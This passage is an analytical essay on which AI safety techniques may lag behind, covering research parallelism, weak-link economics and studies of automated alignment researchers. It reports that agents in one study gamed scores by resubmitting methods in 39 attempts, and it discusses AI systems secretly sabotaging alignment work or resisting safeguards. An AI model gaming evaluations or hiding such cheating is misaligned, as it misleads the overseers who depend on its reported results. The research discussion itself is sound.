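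A company may also require a safeguard that adds little protection in order to comply with the law, or to reassure customers, investors and regulators after a serious security failure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act, and in some cases it applies to models that the company uses only internally.

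Commercial pressure can instead lead a company to do without a safeguard that safety requires. OpenAI's willingness to release Astra with weaker monitoring doesn't show that the weaker monitoring was safe.

A company's requirements still affect which research changes its timetable. If OpenAI won't resume training until containment is ready, work on containment lets training resume sooner, whatever the reason for the rule. But a more capable model then arrives sooner too. If the safeguard satisfies the company's rule without making the model safe enough, speeding it up could do harm, as in the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe.

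## Which parts of safety research lag behind

If safety needs several techniques, it usually makes sense to speed up the one expected to be ready last. Nobody publishes completion dates for safety research, so a funder has to estimate them from how many people work on each technique, how easily they can divide the work, and how much AI can help.

### Where the people are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field into research agendas. One is iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by training on its outputs, as RLHF does. The reviewers estimate that it has more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense", on the teams that most AI companies have for training models after the initial stage. The qualification matters because these teams also make models more useful, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of their time goes to safety.

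It is harder to measure how funding is divided. The review lists most of the AI industry as funders of iterative alignment. It lists five grant-makers, including the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, for research on assistants that learn people's preferences under uncertainty. A list of funders doesn't show how much each one gives, but a technique that also improves products is less likely to run short of money.

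The review also labels each agenda by how difficult a case it targets. Iterative alignment targets the average case, and its supporters assume, among other things, that progress will be smooth and that models will find deception hard. Reverse-engineering models' internals targets the worst case, as does AI control, which tries to get useful work from systems that may be resisting their safeguards. If safety has to hold in the worst case, the technique the 500 people are working on may be inadequate, however soon they finish it.

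These figures are rough because the reviewers aren't specialists in most of the agendas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They left out security and most work on misuse and policy, and say they missed much early-stage research.

Even an exact count of staff would be weak evidence that an agenda lags behind. An agenda may be small because little work remains, because safety doesn't need it, because most researchers doubt it will succeed, or because it is new. Arb Research, for example, describes emergent misalignment as a recent agenda that quickly produced a stream of exciting work.

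Suppose one agenda has 500 people and 5,000 person-years of work left, and another has 20 people and 60 person-years left. If the work divides evenly, the large agenda needs ten years and the small one needs three.

### Work that more people can't finish sooner

Dividing person-years by staff shows how long research will take only if people can do the work at the same time. Soares argues that some of the most important alignment research has to be done in sequence. He illustrates this with a problem that takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are separate five-year projects, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

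Forty researchers can finish all the projects in 25 years, with four on the long projects and 36 on the short ones. Adding another thousand wouldn't shorten that time. Moving researchers from finished short projects to the remaining work wouldn't speed it up either, though it normally would.

Soares thinks research based on observing current systems is easier to divide among researchers than work that needs new concepts. For example, with good enough tools for looking inside an AI system, many researchers could study how it thinks. He compares the conceptual work to Einstein's general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. He adds that some fields advance only when a new generation has learned the old framework well enough to replace it.

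He uses the argument against safety researchers who also make AI more capable and justify this by their alignment progress. In his example, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, the long projects finish a year before it arrives. Speeding up its arrival by two years would leave them unfinished, even if all 900 person-years of divisible work were done in exchange.

One objection from readers was that the examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, while engineers can often divide their work, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that more engineers would help once somebody had worked out what to build.

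Another reader questioned whether anyone can tell in advance which work is sequential, since results from divisible research may reveal the missing concept. Interpretability may be an example, because one reader pointed out that some larger image-recognition networks are easier to interpret than very simple ones. Waiting for better models to study may be one of the sequential steps.

The objection that most affects the structure of the problem is that a complete theory may be unnecessary. Researchers might develop practical methods that are good enough for the next generation of AI, then use that generation to help align the one after it. The long theoretical projects would then be one of two routes to safety. The practical route works only if each generation of methods is ready before the systems that need it.

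Soares makes a convincing case for what follows if safety needs a long sequence of conceptual work, but gives much less evidence that it does. The 25-year figure is only an illustration. A funder should still ask how many steps in any small agenda have to wait for earlier ones, since this can matter more than how many staff it has.

### Weak links in economics

AI could change the order in which techniques arrive by speeding up some research more than the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back a whole process "weak links". A desktop computer user has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

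The same is true of a research project whose stages follow one another. If AI makes half the work ten times faster, that half takes 5% of the original time. The other half still takes 50%, so the whole project takes 55%. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the new time as a share of the old is:

(1 − f) + f/s

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Time needed if that share is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it is instant |
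|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1% |

Once half the work is ten times faster, making that half instant saves only another 5% of the original time. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work instead saves 36% of the original time.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a whole economy in a similar way. In its simplest form, the model is Cornes and Hartley's formula without the weights, and each contribution is the output of one task. Tasks are assumed to be hard to substitute for one another (ρ is below zero), so total output can't exceed the smallest contribution. With two equal tasks and ρ = −1, making one task ten times as productive multiplies total output by 1.82. Producing the original output then takes 55% of the original time, as in the two-stage project.

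A sequence of stages is therefore a weaker-link process, whereas required techniques that separate teams develop in parallel follow the pure weakest-link rule.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Better machines for already automated tasks would have achieved much less. The estimate is preliminary and depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their simulations of the future, growth explodes only once the last weak links have been automated.

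The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, on the view that automation will come sooner. People could disagree about timing in safety research too. If AI becomes good at every kind of research within a year or two, uneven automation won't make any technique lag for long.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies verification as the ultimate weak link, because people would still have to oversee the last 1% even if AI did the other 99%. If that 1% is a share of the time, the work as a whole could still become almost a hundred times faster, as the bottom row of the table shows. Verification limits the speedup much more in research where checking a result takes nearly as long as producing it.

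### Results that are hard to check

One forecaster spent about a week estimating which areas of AI research would speed up first. He scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as task length, the need for new insight and the quality of feedback. The scores combined his judgments with those of three AI models. Higher scores mean that AI should speed up the area sooner.

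The table gives the results for safety. Its last column shows the overall score without the computing-power factor, which favours areas where extra labour can help without many more chips.

| Area of safety research | Quality of feedback | Overall score | Score without computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| AI control | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
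| Scalable oversight | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Alignment theory comes last either way, but its overall score understates how far behind it is. It gets ten out of ten for computing power because theorists need so little. That makes up for poor feedback in a weighted average, but it may not in practice, because producing thousands of theories with little computing power doesn't help much if nobody can tell which are right.

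The five areas of capability research average 6.5, and safety averages 5.2. If this is correct, AI will bring forward the deadline for safety techniques more than it brings forward the techniques themselves. A reader objected that safety researchers can often learn from tasks that take minutes or hours, while measuring the abilities of an AI that works for weeks may take weeks. The forecaster called his conclusions highly uncertain and accepted that one advance could speed up every area almost at once.

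Carlsmith also puts feedback at the centre of the problem. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can check the work: research that improves a measurable score, ordinary science that relies on experiments, and conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in judging the result. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because others could test its predictions.

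He expects empirical alignment research to be about as easy to automate as other sciences, provided the AI systems aren't secretly sabotaging it. Conceptual alignment research is more like philosophy or forecasting the distant future, which people have a worse record of judging. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without a major conceptual advance. If so, the slowest research needn't be finished before AI can help with it.

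One critic answered that experiments also depend on concepts. He had found two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, one about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. Repeating the experiments might confirm both numbers without revealing that one of them measured something else. An AI reviewer could point out such a mistake, and people could then check it, but they have no easy way to confirm a report that nothing is wrong.

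Carlsmith replied that this problem would also affect biology and research on AI capabilities, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That is a good reason to expect better AI scientists, but it is less reassuring about alignment. A company can eventually judge capabilities by whether customers pay for them, while an AI that only appears aligned may sell just as well as one that is.

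### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Researchers at Anthropic have already automated some alignment research whose results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on weak-to-strong generalisation. They describe alignment progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers", which implies that much of the remaining work is divisible. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

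*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. It covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

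The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks per failure. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. They also barred the agents from training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.

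For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the target behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans.

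The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. By their figures, though, an agent costs far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revised version weakens this to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and limits its title to well-characterised failures. The change is sensible, since people choose the benchmarks and AI models grade some of the answers.

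### Whether one method fixed several failures

The main experiment couldn't show whether one method works for every failure, because the agents worked on one failure at a time. They also settled on different methods for different failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some answers to others. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with changes to the internal pattern behind refusals.

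Chen and colleagues then had teams of twelve agents work for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. These agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. The list still included deception and sycophancy, but subjects such as self-harm and child safety replaced jailbreaks and power seeking. All ten behaviours improved in 116 of 340 submissions on the smaller model and 141 of 227 on the larger one.

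One round of training can reduce several failures at once, but some improvements were small. The best acceptable submission for the smaller model closed 54% of the gap on sexual content but only 9% on helping people do harm. The 9% matters more if safety needs every behaviour to reach a high standard.

Another submission did better on nine of the ten behaviours and closed 43% of the gap on helping people do harm. The researchers rejected it because it also refused too many harmless requests. The behaviours mostly improved together, and the main trade-off was between improving them and keeping the model useful. This safety tax limited progress here more than a lack of methods did.

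In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten chosen failures.

### When the slow part sets the date

All these successes come from research where an agent can try to raise a score. Chen and colleagues contrast such research with scalable oversight and with finding out what a model knows but doesn't say, where people can't easily judge success. Failures that nobody has discovered have no benchmark at all. Other failures may appear only when an AI works for days, which slows every experiment on them. In the main study, 150 half-hour training runs would take five agents about 15 hours. If each attempt also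 needed a three-day test, the same search would take about 90 days.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might do more damage where no reliable score exists.

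The effect of uneven automation depends on whether one technique is enough or all are necessary. Suppose a way of training models against known failures needs four more years of research, and a method for overseeing work that people can't check needs ten. AI makes the training research ten times faster and the oversight research 1.25 times faster, which cuts the first to about five months and the second to eight years. If either technique is enough, safety takes about five months instead of four years. If both are necessary, it takes eight years instead of ten, and the tenfold speed-up in training research saves no time.

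When oversight and the training method are both necessary, automation also makes oversight more likely to be pivotal, because oversight's lag behind the training method grows from six years to more than seven and a half. On present evidence, research whose results are hard to check is the most likely to arrive last. A funder who thinks safety needs such research should therefore put more human effort into it as AI takes over the measurable work.

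Some of that effort could go into making progress easier to measure. The forecaster recommends building models with deliberate flaws for researchers to study and designing better experiments for testing oversight methods. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Such work could speed up a lagging technique by letting AI contribute to it, but only if the tests measure the right thing. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap there, but it closed only 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third.
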